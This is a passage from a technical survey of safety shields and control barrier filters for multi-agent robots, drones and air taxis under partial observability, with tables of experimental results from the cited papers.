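| Yes, gradual | Conflict (full method) | 2.42 | 28.59 s | 15.1% |

The variant that is penalised for every filter correction had by far the fewest conflicts and reached the fewest waypoints. It behaved similarly with four drones in the training environment, where it had a conflict rate of 2.7 per cent and reached 1.26 of 2 waypoints, compared with 5.4 per cent and 1.78 for the full method. Drones that learn never to trigger the filter mostly learn to stay away from one another, and so from the waypoints they share, which makes a low conflict rate alone a poor measure of success.

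Training with the filter made the clearest difference. For each of the three penalties that the researchers tried with and without it, the filter lowered the conflict rate in all three test scenarios and left the number of waypoints equal or higher. The conflict penalty made less difference. With six drones, it raised the average from 2.33 to 2.42 waypoints, with a standard deviation of 0.20 for both variants. In the simulated version of the three-drone flight, the variant without any penalty did slightly better on waypoints (2.78 against 2.71) and travel time (16.09 seconds against 16.91), but had a slightly higher conflict rate (11.8 per cent against 10.8).

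### Air taxis at rush hour

The drones can hover, so the filter alone was enough to keep them safe in the ablation tests. Air taxis can't stop, and they need at least a minute to fly a full circle. Choi and colleagues simulated a peak hour over the San Francisco Bay Area, with a minimum distance of 1,500 feet between aircraft. In the simulated emergency, central traffic control has failed and each aircraft has to decide for itself. In one scenario, eight aircraft on separate routes merge into a single corridor. In the other, 16 aircraft fly along two corridors that cross.

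They ran 25 episodes with each of three policies. According to the project page, *Layered-Safe-MARL* (2025), even the safety-blind policy flew with the filter.

| | Travel time | Near-collisions | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Merging, 8 aircraft* | | | |
| Safety-blind | 675.6 s | 0.055% | 2.4% |
| Filter in training, no penalty | 617.9 s | 0.042% | 5.5% |
| Full method | 450.5 s | 0.021% | 3.2% |
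| *Crossing, 16 aircraft* | | | |
| Safety-blind | 987.4 s | 0.058% | 2.1% |
| Filter in training, no penalty | 780.5 s | 0.129% | 3.8% |
| Full method | 660.8 s | 0.056% | 1.6% |

The full method cut travel time by a third in both scenarios. Near-collisions fell by more than half in the merging scenario, but in the crossing scenario they were almost as frequent as with the safety-blind policy. Some near-collisions remained in both scenarios even though the filter was always active, as expected when a filter deals with one neighbour at a time.

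In the merging scenario, the conflict rate was also higher with the full method (3.2 per cent) than with the safety-blind policy (2.4 per cent), even though the full method is designed to avoid conflicts. Shorter flights may explain part of the difference. If the rates are shares of flight time, an average trip includes about 14 seconds of conflict with the full method and 16 seconds with the safety-blind policy. An aircraft that flies far from the corridor has fewer neighbours but takes longer to arrive.

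The penalty helped more here than it did for the drones. Training with the filter alone shortened trips but raised the conflict rate above the safety-blind level in both scenarios and more than doubled near-collisions in the crossing scenario. These aircraft had learned to rely on a filter that can't resolve every encounter with several neighbours. Adding the penalty reduced conflicts, near-collisions and travel time in both scenarios.

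Choi and colleagues state that their formal guarantee covers only pairs, and that encounters between three or more agents depend on what the policy has learned. All the analysis is in two dimensions, so aircraft can't avoid each other by climbing or descending. The real drones relied on a motion-capture system, not their own sensors, to locate their neighbours. The system measured every position 100 times per second, and one laptop ran all three policies and selected what each drone was supposed to see. The researchers did not test how a limited communication range would affect the flights, and they flew no fixed-wing aircraft.

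## Shields for agents that see different things

A shield looks up the current state and returns the actions that are safe in it. An agent that sees only part of the scene can't use a shield this way, because several states may fit what it has observed. The actions it is allowed to take must be safe in all those states, whatever allowed actions its teammates take. An extension of the usual backward computation can find such sets of actions for one agent, but no algorithm can do so in every case for several agents that can't communicate.

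### One observer and a set of possible states

Suppose a single controller steers both robots on the line, and its sensor shows the gap between them but not their closing speed. At the start, the gap is 3 m and the closing speed could be 0, 1 or 2 m/s. Only braking is safe at 2 m/s, so the controller has to brake, even though holding the speed would also be safe at 1 m/s. One second later, the controller can work out the speed from the gap, which is 1.5 m if the robots had been closing at 2 m/s, 2.5 m if at 1 m/s, and still 3 m if they had been standing still. From then on, it can use the ordinary shield.

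The set of states that fit the history so far is called the belief support. If it is $B$ before action $a$, and the agent then observes $z$, the new set is

$$B'=\{\,s':\ \text{some } s\in B \text{ has } P(s'\mid s,a)>0,\ \text{and } O(z\mid s')>0\,\},$$

where $P$ gives the probability of each next state and $O$ the probability of each observation. The update only needs to know which transitions and observations are possible. As Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, explain, the exact probabilities don't matter if the rule forbids any chance of a violation. Two beliefs with the same support are then either both safe or both unsafe.

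The backward computation can therefore run on sets of states instead of single states. It starts by discarding every set that contains a forbidden state, and the sets that remain at the end form the winning region. The shield permits an action only if every observation that might follow it leads to a set in this region. Junges and colleagues also require that the agent can still reach its goal with probability one, which keeps it out of dead ends.

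Their example of a small maze shows why the shield has to track history. Three corridors lead down from a top row of cells, and the cells halfway down them look the same. The goal is at the bottom of the middle corridor, and traps are at the bottom of the outer two. An agent that starts halfway down one of the outer corridors must go up, across and then down the middle. If it reacted only to its latest observation, it would turn back halfway down the middle corridor, because that cell looks like the one it started from.

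Tracking sets takes a lot of computation because 20 states can form more than a million sets, and in the worst case the time to compute the winning region grows exponentially with the number of states. Junges and colleagues build the region piece by piece with a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that looks for values of true-or-false variables that meet a list of conditions. The region they find may be smaller than the largest one, so the shield can be too cautious, but it is still safe. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) stores only the winning region and checks each action when a planner considers it, instead of listing the permitted actions for every set in advance.

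### Learning behind such a shield, and removing it

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) combined these shields with deep reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. They tested the combination on six grid tasks, such as crossing a maze of traps from an uncertain starting position or escaping from a faster robot with limited vision. For a rule that only forbids certain states, the shield's model must include every transition that happens, but it may also include some that never do.

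Giving the agent the belief support is not enough to make it safe. In the maze of traps, Carr and colleagues show an unshielded agent that could be in any of several cells. Going south was dangerous from some of them, but the agent's network valued south at 784 and west at 733. The agent went south twice and hit a trap. It had the set of cells it might be in, but it still weighed a possible crash against a faster route.

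The researchers also tried switching the shield off after the first 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes, either suddenly or by applying it less and less often. The table gives the number of episodes with a violation, averaged over the six tasks:

| | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
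| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |

Carr and colleagues conclude that agents remain safe after initial learning with a shield, so designers can eventually disable a shield that is too conservative. Their figures support only the weaker claim that an agent that gradually loses its shield learns to imitate it and rarely breaks the rule. Five violations remain, and there is no bound on how many would occur in a new situation. Removing the shield may be acceptable where a violation is merely unfortunate, which is one of the uses the paper proposes, but the agent still needs a shield where a violation must never happen.

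### Dividing a large problem into parts

Dividing the problem can reduce the number of sets. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) splits the state space into regions, such as the four quadrants of a map, and computes a separate shield for each. Each region's model also includes the states just across its border, represented as places where the agent stops. During operation, each shield receives the part of the belief support that lies in its region. The agent may take only actions that all of these shields permit.

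Computing the shield in parts saves more time as the problem grows. A 10-by-10 maze of traps took 55 seconds in parts and 598 seconds in one piece. A 20-by-20 maze took 1,605 seconds in parts, while the single computation had not finished after about 28 hours. The paper puts the overall gain at two orders of magnitude, but its table shows a smaller gain. The largest problem of known size solved in parts has 49,235 states, about five times as many as the largest solved with a single shield.

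Neither kind of shield allowed a violation during or after training. Agents with the divided shields completed their task in 75 per cent of training runs, compared with 90 per cent for a single shield, and both reached 95 per cent after training. The researchers chose the regions by hand. Their proof shows that no permitted action enters a forbidden state, but not that a permitted action always exists. For example, if the agent could be in either of two regions, and the only safe action in one is unsafe in the other, each regional shield permits some action but no action is permitted by both.

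### Several observers and a limit on what algorithms can do

If the members of a team could share everything they observe, the same methods would apply as for a single observer. Without communication, each agent has its own set of possible states and must also allow for everything its teammates might have seen, because the actions they are permitted to take depend on it. The local shields of Brorholt and colleagues avoid this difficulty only when each agent observes all the variables that its own safety rule depends on.

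*Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries* (2026) recounts a 1990 result by Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner about two processes that receive different inputs and can't communicate. They proved that it is undecidable whether two such processes can jointly satisfy a given specification in linear temporal logic, a standard language for rules about sequences of events. This means that no algorithm gives a correct answer in finite time for every specification.

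*Global Winning Conditions in Synthesis of Distributed Systems with Causal Memory* (2021) outlines the proof, which uses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The specification requires each process to output the successive memory contents of the same machine until it halts. The environment can make one process start later than the other, and it compares their outputs to check that each step follows from the last. Neither process can observe how far along the other is, so they can pass every check only by simulating the machine correctly. The specification can therefore be satisfied exactly when the machine halts, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it halts.

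The problem is decidable if the agents can be ranked so that each one can work out everything the agents below it have observed. Two drones would meet this condition if one received all of the other's sensor data, but not if each saw something hidden from the other. Tripakis (2001), in *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control*, found the same boundary in a related problem, which is decidable for one observer and undecidable for two or more.

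Undecidability rules out a method that finds a shield whenever one exists and reports that there is none whenever one doesn't. A particular team may still have a shield. In control theory, an algorithm can decide whether separate controllers can enforce a safety rule if they may stop the system before it completes its task. The question becomes undecidable when they must also ensure that the system can always finish.

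Limiting the memory of the shields also makes the problem decidable. If each permission depends only on the latest observation, there are finitely many possible shields, and a computer could in principle test them all. *Distributed Synthesis for Parameterized Temporal Logics* (2017) describes bounded synthesis, a general method of this kind that searches for solutions of a fixed size. The number of candidates can still be enormous, about $7\times10^{29}$ for two agents with five actions and ten observations each.

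### Choosing permissions that fit together

Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024), in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, developed a practical method for this case. Their 2022 algorithm needed all the agents to observe the same information. The new one also starts from a centralised shield, which gives the safe joint actions $CS(q)$ for every state $q$, but it allows each agent $i$ to receive its own observation $o_i$. The aim is to find a permission $D_i(o_i)$ for each agent and observation such that

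$$\emptyset\neq D_1(o_1)\times\dots\times D_n(o_n)\subseteq CS(q)$$

for every reachable state $q$ and all observations that the agents might receive in it.

Their example has two agents, two actions and two states. In state $s_0$ both agents must take the same action, and in $s_1$ they must take opposite actions. Agent 1 can tell the states apart but agent 2 can't. Each state offers two safe product sets, each containing a single joint action. The designer has to choose one per state, which gives four combinations:

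| Chosen in $s_0$ | Chosen in $s_1$ | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(a_0,a_0)$ | $(a_0,a_1)$ | always $a_0$ | $a_0$ in one state, $a_1$ in the other | fails |
| $(a_0,a_0)$ | $(a_1,a_0)$ | $a_0$ in $s_0$, $a_1$ in $s_1$ | always $a_0$ | works |
| $(a_1,a_1)$ | $(a_0,a_1)$ | $a_1$ in $s_0$, $a_0$ in $s_1$ | always $a_1$ | works |
| $(a_1,a_1)$ | $(a_1,a_0)$ | always $a_1$ | $a_1$ in one state, $a_0$ in the other | fails |

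In the first and last rows, agent 2 has to act differently in two states that look the same to it. Its permitted actions are the intersection of $\{a_0\}$ and $\{a_1\}$, which is empty. In the middle rows, agent 2 takes the same action in both states, and agent 1, which can tell the states apart, adapts its action to the state. If neither agent could tell the states apart, all four combinations would fail.

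The same conflict can arise between robots on a 3-by-3 grid that see only adjacent squares and must keep moving. Suppose robot 1 is in the top left corner and robot 2 is out of sight in either the top right or the bottom left corner. If robot 1 has to give way in both cases, it must go down when robot 2 is in the top right and right when robot 2 is in the bottom left, so no move is safe in both cases. If robot 1 has the right of way over a robot in the top right corner, it can always go right.

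The simplest algorithm picks one maximal product set for each state, takes the intersections and reports failure if any of them is empty. Trying all the combinations is impractical because their number grows exponentially with the number of states. Melcer and colleagues therefore express the choice as a satisfiability problem with two kinds of true-or-false variables. The variable $x_{q,d}$ is true if the product set $d$ is the choice for state $q$, and $y_{i,o,a}$ is true if agent $i$ may take action $a$ after observing $o$. The conditions are:

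- For each state $q$, exactly one $x_{q,d}$ is true.
- If $x_{q,d}$ is true and $d$ does not include action $a$ for agent $i$, then $y_{i,o,a}$ is false for every observation $o$ that agent $i$ might receive in $q$.
- For each agent $i$ and observation $o$, at least one $y_{i,o,a}$ is true.

The two-state example needs only ten variables. Any solution the solver finds is a safe set of permissions that always leaves every agent at least one action.

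The algorithm always finishes, but it sometimes reports failure even though a shield exists. That shield may need more memory than the search allows, or it may work by keeping the team away from states that the agents would confuse. The search can miss the second kind because the encoding requires permissions for every state that the centralised shield lets the team reach.

Agents can be given memory by including earlier observations in their current one. In one test environment, two agents have momentum but see only each other's relative position, so the same observation fits many velocities and the search fails. If each agent also uses its previous observation, it can work out the velocity from the change in position, and the search succeeds. Longer histories make the computation much larger and slower. In a 6-by-6 grid, the number of variables rises from about 15,000 without history to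 603,000 with one earlier observation and 26 million with two, while the computation time rises from less than 0.1 seconds to 3 seconds and then to 273 seconds.

### What the decomposed shields permit in practice

In the first new test, two agents move on a grid and can see each other only within two squares. Even the simplest choice of product sets works here. Agents more than two squares apart can't collide in the next step, so all their actions are safe whenever they can't see each other. On one map with random starting positions, unshielded agents averaged 113 violations in 100 test episodes, while shielded agents had none and earned more reward. Two of the four maps were too hard for the agents with or without a shield.

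The second test, called Flashlight, is harder. Agents see only adjacent squares and must move at every step. Each can switch on a light that lets the agents see each other up to five squares away for one step, and the light then takes several steps to recharge. The shield's model leaves out the charge level and assumes that switching on the light may always fail. Only the satisfiability method found shields here. The table shows the mean return on the 6-by-6 grid with random starting positions, and the violations of unshielded agents per 100 test episodes:

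| Recharge time | Shield without history | One earlier observation | Two earlier observations | Centralised shield | No shield | Violations without shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 65.4 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 84.7 | 83.4 | 7.2 |
| 4 steps | 53.1 | 68.5 | 72.0 | 83.7 | 82.7 | 5.1 |
| 5 steps | −20.6 | 56.0 | 67.1 | 81.6 | 83.5 | 5.2 |
| 6 steps | −23.8 | 30.0 | 62.9 | 76.9 | 83.5 | 5.5 |

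All the shielded agents avoided violations. An agent without history has to follow fixed traffic rules for each square when it can't see its teammate, but an agent with history can move freely for a short time after the light goes out if it has just seen its teammate. History matters more when the light is available less often. With a recharge time of six steps, using two earlier observations more than doubled the return compared with using one.

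On a 10-by-10 grid, shielded agents given one earlier observation had a return of 57.2 when the light recharged in two steps, compared with 43.2 without a shield. When the light took four steps to recharge, their return fell to −55.1, compared with 49.8 without a shield. Melcer and colleagues conclude that their shields are often permissive enough for agents to solve difficult tasks, but in Flashlight this holds only if the agents can look around often or remember enough. Each figure comes from ten training runs, and some of the differences are uncertain.

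### Shields that remember

Remembering a fixed number of earlier observations doesn't help if the observations never change. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) gives each agent a shield that tracks how far a plan has progressed. In the paper's example, two blind agents have routes that cross. The first should go through the crossing while the second waits, and then the second should follow.

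No shield that depends only on the current observation can get both agents to their targets. The agents' observations never change, so their permissions would never change either. As at the doorway, at most one agent could have permission to enter the crossing, so the other would never get through. Such a shield could still prevent collisions by making both agents stand still forever, so Yang and Yoshida go too far when they say that none can be constructed.

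Their method starts with a shield process, a short program in which the designer specifies the safe behaviour of the whole team. Its main building blocks are:

- $Sh.P$: the next state must lie in the set $Sh$, after which the process continues as $P$.
- $P_1\,\|_g\,P_2$: the process continues as $P_1$ if the current state lies in the set $g$, and otherwise as $P_2$.
- $\mu X.P$: the process $P$ starts again wherever $X$ appears in it.
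- *idle* and *fail*: the process ends successfully or unsuccessfully.

The process for the blind agents is $(Sh_1.Sh_2.Sh_3.\textit{idle})\,\|_g\,\textit{fail}$. The set $g$ contains the known starting state, and $Sh_1$, $Sh_2$ and $Sh_3$ specify where both agents should be after one, two and three steps.

A program then turns the process into a global machine that records the current position in the process and the set of states the team might be in. At each step, the machine finds the joint actions that lead from every one of these states into the next required set, and selects the largest product set among them. This gives each agent one permission. The agents can't run the global machine themselves because it takes the true state as input.

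The last stage projects the global machine to a local machine for each agent. The state of a local machine is a belief, in this case the set of global machine states that fit what the agent has observed. When the agent receives a new observation, its local machine updates every member of the set and drops those that no longer fit. The agent's permission is then

$$D_i(b)=\bigcap_{m\in b}U_i(m),$$

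where $b$ is the belief and $U_i(m)$ is the permission that the global machine gives agent $i$ in its state $m$.

The blind agents learn nothing from their observations, but each local machine still advances by one stage per step. The second agent's shield permits it to wait at first and to move later, so the shields work like a timetable. Yang and Yoshida checked the result with PRISM, a program that computes the lowest and highest probability of an event over all policies the agents might follow. The probabilities of a collision and of a shield failure were both zero.

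### When the shield has no answer

A shield failure occurs when a local machine can't give its agent any set of actions guaranteed to be safe. To see how often this happens, Yang and Yoshida placed two or three agents on small, crowded grids. Each agent sees the cells within a given radius and the rough direction of its target, and picks randomly from its permitted actions, which include standing still. The only forbidden event is two agents occupying the same cell.

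The researchers compared a cautious shield process with a permissive one. The cautious process, $\mu X.S_{\text{safe}}.X$, requires only that the next state be safe. Because it doesn't distinguish between situations, it permits few actions that aren't safe in all of them, and it often makes the agents stay where they are. The permissive process has a separate branch for each combination of observations the agents might receive, so the actions each branch permits have to be safe in far fewer states.

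| Setting | Radius | Collisions, no shield | Targets reached, no shield | Targets reached, cautious | Targets reached, permissive | Shield failures, permissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 grid, 2 agents | 2 | 72.7% | 27.3% | 5.1% | 92.9% | 0% |
| 4×4 grid, 2 agents | 1 | 72.7% | 27.3% | 5.5% | 90.6% | 0% |
| 4×4 grid, 2 agents | 0 | 72.7% | 27.3% | 4.6% | 29.5% | 32.5% |
| 4×4 grid, 3 agents | 2 | 96.9% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 53.3% | 2.2% |
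| 4×4 grid, 3 agents | 1 | 96.9% | 3.1% | 0.6% | 25.6% | 41.4% |
| 3×3 grid, 3 agents | 1 | 98.6% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 29.2% | 36.3% |

Agents never collided with either shield, and the cautious shield never failed. With two agents, the permissive shield works almost as well at radius 1 as at radius 2, but at radius 0 it fails in about a third of runs. With three agents, radius 1 is also insufficient. Agents need to see far enough to know which others might enter the cells around them, and this becomes more important as the grid gets more crowded.

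The absence of collisions means less when a shield can fail, because the guarantee lasts only as long as every shield has an answer. Yang and Yoshida don't specify what the agents do after a failure, but a real robot has to do something. Standing still would be safe on these grids if all the agents did it together. If only one agent stops, another may still have permission to enter its cell, on the assumption that it will leave, because the other agents don't know that its shield has failed.

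An agent can also miss a failure of the global machine. Its local machine reports a failure only if every possibility in its belief has failed, and otherwise ignores the failed ones. The agent may therefore keep receiving permissions after the global machine has failed, and those permissions are not guaranteed to be safe in the true state.

Collisions were avoidable even where the shield failed, because all the agents could safely stand still in every state. A shield that never fails therefore exists at every radius, and the cautious shield is one. The permissive shield fails because it selects the largest product set for each situation separately, so an agent may have no action that is allowed in all the situations that look the same to it. Melcer and colleagues' simplest algorithm has the same weakness. Yang and Yoshida suggest adding the satisfiability method in future work, which could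 remove some of the failures without making the agents stand still.

The two methods also differ in when they can fail. If the search by Melcer and colleagues fails, it fails before deployment, and the designer knows that there is no shield to install. Any shield it produces always leaves each agent an action. The shields of Yang and Yoshida can fail while the agents are moving, but the designer can use PRISM to compute the highest possible probability of failure in advance. If that probability and the highest probability of a collision are both zero, as for the blind agents, the guarantee is as strong as that of an ordinary shield. If failure remains possible, the team needs a further layer, such as an emergency manoeuvre that is safe even when only one agent carries it out.

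## Barrier filters with limited sensing and uncertain state estimates

A shield can track every state that fits an agent's observations because its model has finitely many states. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so a barrier filter needs other ways to allow for what a robot can't observe. The robot may have neighbours beyond sensor range, may measure the positions of nearer ones inaccurately, and doesn't know what any of them will do next. Researchers have mostly treated these problems separately, and their methods give different kinds of guarantees.

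### How far an agent has to see

A filter can react only to neighbours that the robot has detected. The sensing radius $R$ therefore has to cover the whole manoeuvre that keeps two robots apart. If they close at speed $v$, can brake at a combined rate $b$ and start braking after a delay $\tau$, then

$$R\ \ge\ d_{\min}+v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2b},$$

where $d_{\min}$ is the minimum distance. For the two robots on the line, each driving at 1 m/s and braking at 0.5 m/s², with a delay of 0.1 s:

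- The minimum distance is 1 m.
- During the delay the gap shrinks by 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 m.
- Braking from a closing speed of 2 m/s at 1 m/s² takes another 2 m.

If both robots brake, they need a sensing radius of 3.2 m. If only one gives way, the manoeuvre takes 4 m instead of 2 m, so the radius has to be 5.2 m.

A sensing radius of 3.2 m also makes the robots brake abruptly. With a gain of 0.5, the CBVF filter would begin to slow them at a gap of 7 m if they could sense that far. If a neighbour first appears at 3.2 m, the filter immediately applies 95 per cent of full braking.

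Robots with a shorter sensing range can still be safe if they drive more slowly. With a sensing radius of 2 m, the formula limits each robot to about 0.66 m/s, even when no neighbour is in sight. The same reasoning applies at a blind corner, where the wall limits how far the robot can see.

### One barrier for a changing neighbourhood

As robots move, neighbours enter and leave the sensing radius $R$. A filter with one constraint per neighbour gains and loses constraints abruptly, and the constraints may conflict. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a single graph control barrier function (GCBF) for the whole neighbourhood. The graph has a node for each agent and each detected obstacle point, and a link between each agent and whatever it observes within $R$.

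The function $h$ takes the states of agent $i$ and its neighbours, written $x_{\mathcal N_i}$. It is a GCBF if the agents have local policies under which

$$\dot h(x_{\mathcal N_i})\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h(x_{\mathcal N_i})\quad\text{for every agent } i,$$

where $\dot h$ includes the effect of the neighbours' movements as well as the agent's own. The condition has to hold for all agents at once, so a valid GCBF excludes leaky corners.

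The definition also requires that a neighbour at distance $R$ has no effect on $h$ or on its slope. Without this rule, $h$ could jump from positive to negative when a neighbour came into view, and the usual barrier argument would fail. One way to satisfy the rule is to give each neighbour a weight that fades out with distance:

$$h=\xi_1\Big(\sum_j w(d_{ij})\,\xi_2(x_i,x_j)\Big),\qquad w(d)=\Big(1-\frac dR\Big)^2\ \text{for } d<R,\ \text{and } 0 \text{ beyond.}$$

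Here $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are any smooth functions, and this $w$ is one simple choice. Both the weight and its slope are zero at $d=R$, so a neighbour's contribution changes smoothly as it enters or leaves that range. The function has a fixed number of neighbour slots, set to the largest number of neighbours that fit within $R$ without colliding, so a safe agent never has to drop a close neighbour to make room for another.

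The main theorem covers teams of any size. Suppose $h$ is a GCBF, and the agents are at safe distances whenever $h\ge 0$ for all of them. If the team starts with $h\ge 0$ for every agent and its actions always satisfy the barrier condition, no agent ever collides. While an agent's neighbours stay the same, the barrier condition keeps its $h$ non-negative. Because $h$ is continuous when the neighbours change, it stays non-negative then too, and the same argument applies until the next change.

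Zhang and colleagues present the theorem as a way to transfer a certificate from a small team to a large one. This works only if the condition holds in teams of every size, as the definition requires. Each neighbour's action depends on its own neighbours, so the condition for one agent involves agents up to two sensing radii away. Checking the condition with eight agents does not cover every arrangement that can occur among a thousand. The paper also assumes that the sensing radius is large enough for the theorem to apply.

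### What is lost when the barrier is a network

A quadratic program could use a graph control barrier function (GCBF) $h$ to filter the agents' actions, but each agent's constraint includes its neighbours' actions, so the program must solve for the whole team's actions jointly. GCBF+ solves this centralized program only during training. It trains one graph neural network to represent $h$ and another to imitate the program's solutions from local observations. In operation, each agent chooses its actions with the second network, and no separate filter checks them.

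Training penalises $h$ for being negative in safe states, for being positive in collisions and for breaking the barrier condition. The algorithm decides which states are safe by simulating the current policy for 32 steps, about one second. Shortening the simulation to four steps lowered the safety rate, because the algorithm then labelled states as safe when a collision was already unavoidable.

The theorem doesn't cover the trained networks. Training penalises violations at sampled states but doesn't check the states between them, and the policy only approximates the program's solutions. The network also computes its neighbour weights with a softmax, whose outputs can be very small but never exactly zero. Zhang and colleagues observed that the weights approached zero near the sensing radius, which is weaker than the definition requires. They acknowledge that proving the networks safe is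 difficult, if not impossible.

Experimental results improved greatly in 2024. After training with eight agents, the method kept over 80 per cent of agents free of collisions in simulations with more than 1,000, though that still allows nearly 200 in every thousand to collide. With 1,024 agents and 128 obstacles, but at least 16 times as much space, more than 98 per cent reached their goals safely. In the crowded tests, InforMARL, which learned from a collision penalty, brought nearly all agents to their goals but had many more collisions. A hand-designed barrier with emergency braking was almost perfectly safe, but few of its agents reached their goals.

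GCBF+ agents also reached fewer goals as crowding increased, because they had no way to resolve deadlocks. In 32 flights, six real Crazyflie drones swapped places without colliding. An external system measured their positions, so the flights did not test onboard sensing.

Later work has improved parts of the method:

- Bousias, Lindemann and Pappas (2025), in *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions*, built in the fact that rotating or shifting the whole scene does not change whether it is safe. With 512 simulated quadrotors, about 90 per cent avoided collisions, compared with 78 per cent for GCBF+.
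- *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (2025) learns the barrier and the policy together and no longer needs a ready-made controller that heads for the goal. This is the DG-PPO method that Choi and colleagues used as a comparison.
- *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning* (2025) trains a third network to estimate the cost of reaching the goal, alongside the barrier and the policy.

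Deadlocks remain a problem. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026) places a planner above the GCBF+ controller but omits obstacles from its scaling tests because GCBF+ is known to get stuck among them.

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) can check larger networks than exact logical reasoning can, because it uses linear bounds on the network's output instead. However, *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (November 2026) still describes the GCBF+ certificate as unverified, so the evidence that trained graph barriers work in larger teams comes from experiments.

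### Allowing for measurement errors

If a sensor's error has a known limit, a barrier filter can allow for it by assuming the worst. Take the two robots that control their speeds directly, with a gain of 0.5 per second. Each measures the gap as $\hat d$, with an error of at most $\varepsilon$. The true gap is then at least $\hat d-\varepsilon$, so the filter enforces

$$a_1+a_2\ \le\ 0.5\,(\hat d-\varepsilon-1).$$

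Subtracting the maximum error from the measured gap gives a condition at least as strict as the one for the true gap, so the original safety proof still applies. With a measured gap of 3 m and an error of up to 0.2 m, the permitted closing speed falls from 1 m/s to 0.9 m/s. The robots come to rest at a measured gap of 1.2 m, which means a true gap between 1 m and 1.4 m.

The two robots will usually measure slightly different gaps. This does no harm if each is limited to half of the closing speed that its own measurement permits. Neither robot's share can exceed half of what the true gap permits, so their combined closing speed stays within the true limit even if they don't exchange measurements.

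When the robots control their accelerations, errors in speed matter as well. Suppose the measured closing speed $\hat v$ may be wrong by up to $\eta$. The margin left after full braking is then at least

$$V_{\text{low}}=(\hat d-\varepsilon-1)-\frac{(\hat v+\eta)^2}{2}.$$

With errors of 0.2 m in the gap and 0.1 m/s in the closing speed, the smallest acceptable gap at a measured closing speed of 1 m/s rises from 1.5 m to 1.8 m. The required braking also increases, for example from 0.71 m/s² to 0.84 m/s² at a measured gap of 3 m and a measured closing speed of 1.5 m/s.

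Noise can make the program infeasible even when the robots are safe. If one reading is 0.2 m too high and the next 0.2 m too low, $V_{\text{low}}$ drops by 0.4 m although the robots have hardly moved, and the filter may require more braking than they can deliver. The robots still stay safe if both brake fully, because full braking never reduces the true margin.

Many sensors have no firm limit on their error. If a sensor takes ten readings per second and 99.9 per cent of them are accurate to within 0.2 m, about 36 readings per hour are off by more than 0.2 m. A wider margin covers more of these errors but takes up more space. Missing a neighbour altogether is worse, because there is then no measured gap to which a margin can be applied.

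### Barriers on beliefs

If a team can't rule out a violation, it can try to limit its probability. Ahmadi, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions*, place the barrier on the belief, here a probability distribution over the states of the whole team. All the agents share their observations, and after each joint action $\mathbf a$ and joint observation $\mathbf o$ they update the belief by Bayes' rule:

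$$b'(s')\ \propto\ O(\mathbf a,s',\mathbf o)\sum_s T(s,\mathbf a,s')\,b(s).$$

The belief is a known quantity that changes in steps, so a barrier can constrain it as it would any other state. To keep the probability of a forbidden state below 5 per cent, the designer can set

$$h(b)=0.05-\Pr\nolimits_b(\text{forbidden}),\qquad h(b')\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,h(b),$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the risk is now 1 per cent, so that $h=0.04$. The next belief must have $h\ge 0.02$, which permits a risk of up to 3 per cent, and the one after that up to 4 per cent. The risk can approach the limit but never exceed it.

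The filter first predicts the belief that the team's preferred joint action would produce. If that belief fails the test, the filter checks every joint action and selects the safe one whose immediate reward is closest to that of the preferred action. For three robots with five moves each, it checks 125 joint actions.

Ahmadi and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulation with a drone, a small tracked robot and a Segway that had to collect a sample. The Segway had no outward-looking sensors and relied on the other two to find safe ground. Each of its moves needed at least a 95 per cent chance of ending in a safe cell. The unfiltered policy reached the sample but broke this rule on the way. The filtered policy also reached the sample, by a longer route. They showed only one mission and reported no success rates.

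The 5 per cent limit applies to each move, so the risk accumulates over a sequence of moves. A robot that took the full risk on each of 20 moves would have only a 36 per cent chance of completing them all safely, assuming independent outcomes. The prediction step is also weaker than the theorem requires. The next belief depends on an observation the robots make only after moving, but the algorithm computes it with the observation they already have. A strict filter would check every possible next observation. There is also no proof that some joint action will always pass the test.

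The most demanding assumption is that communication is free of noise and delay. If communication is noisy or delayed, the robots' beliefs may differ, and each might carry out its part of a different joint action. The paper leaves this case to future work.

### Learning what others intend

Even with perfect measurements, a robot may not know whether its neighbour intends to give way. On the line, a filter that always assumes the worst case makes a robot at full speed give way 2 m earlier than necessary when its neighbour is cooperative, even if that neighbour has already begun to brake.

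A belief-space safety filter takes into account that the robot will learn about others during the encounter. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, describes the filter, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2023, and adds a way to verify it. The other agent has a hidden type $\theta$, such as its destination or willingness to cooperate, and each type has a known set of possible actions $U_\theta$. The robot maintains a probability $b(\theta)$ for each type. It then considers only actions that belong to a sufficiently likely type:

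$$\hat U(x,b)=\bigcup_{\theta:\ b(\theta)\ge\epsilon_\theta}U_\theta(x).$$

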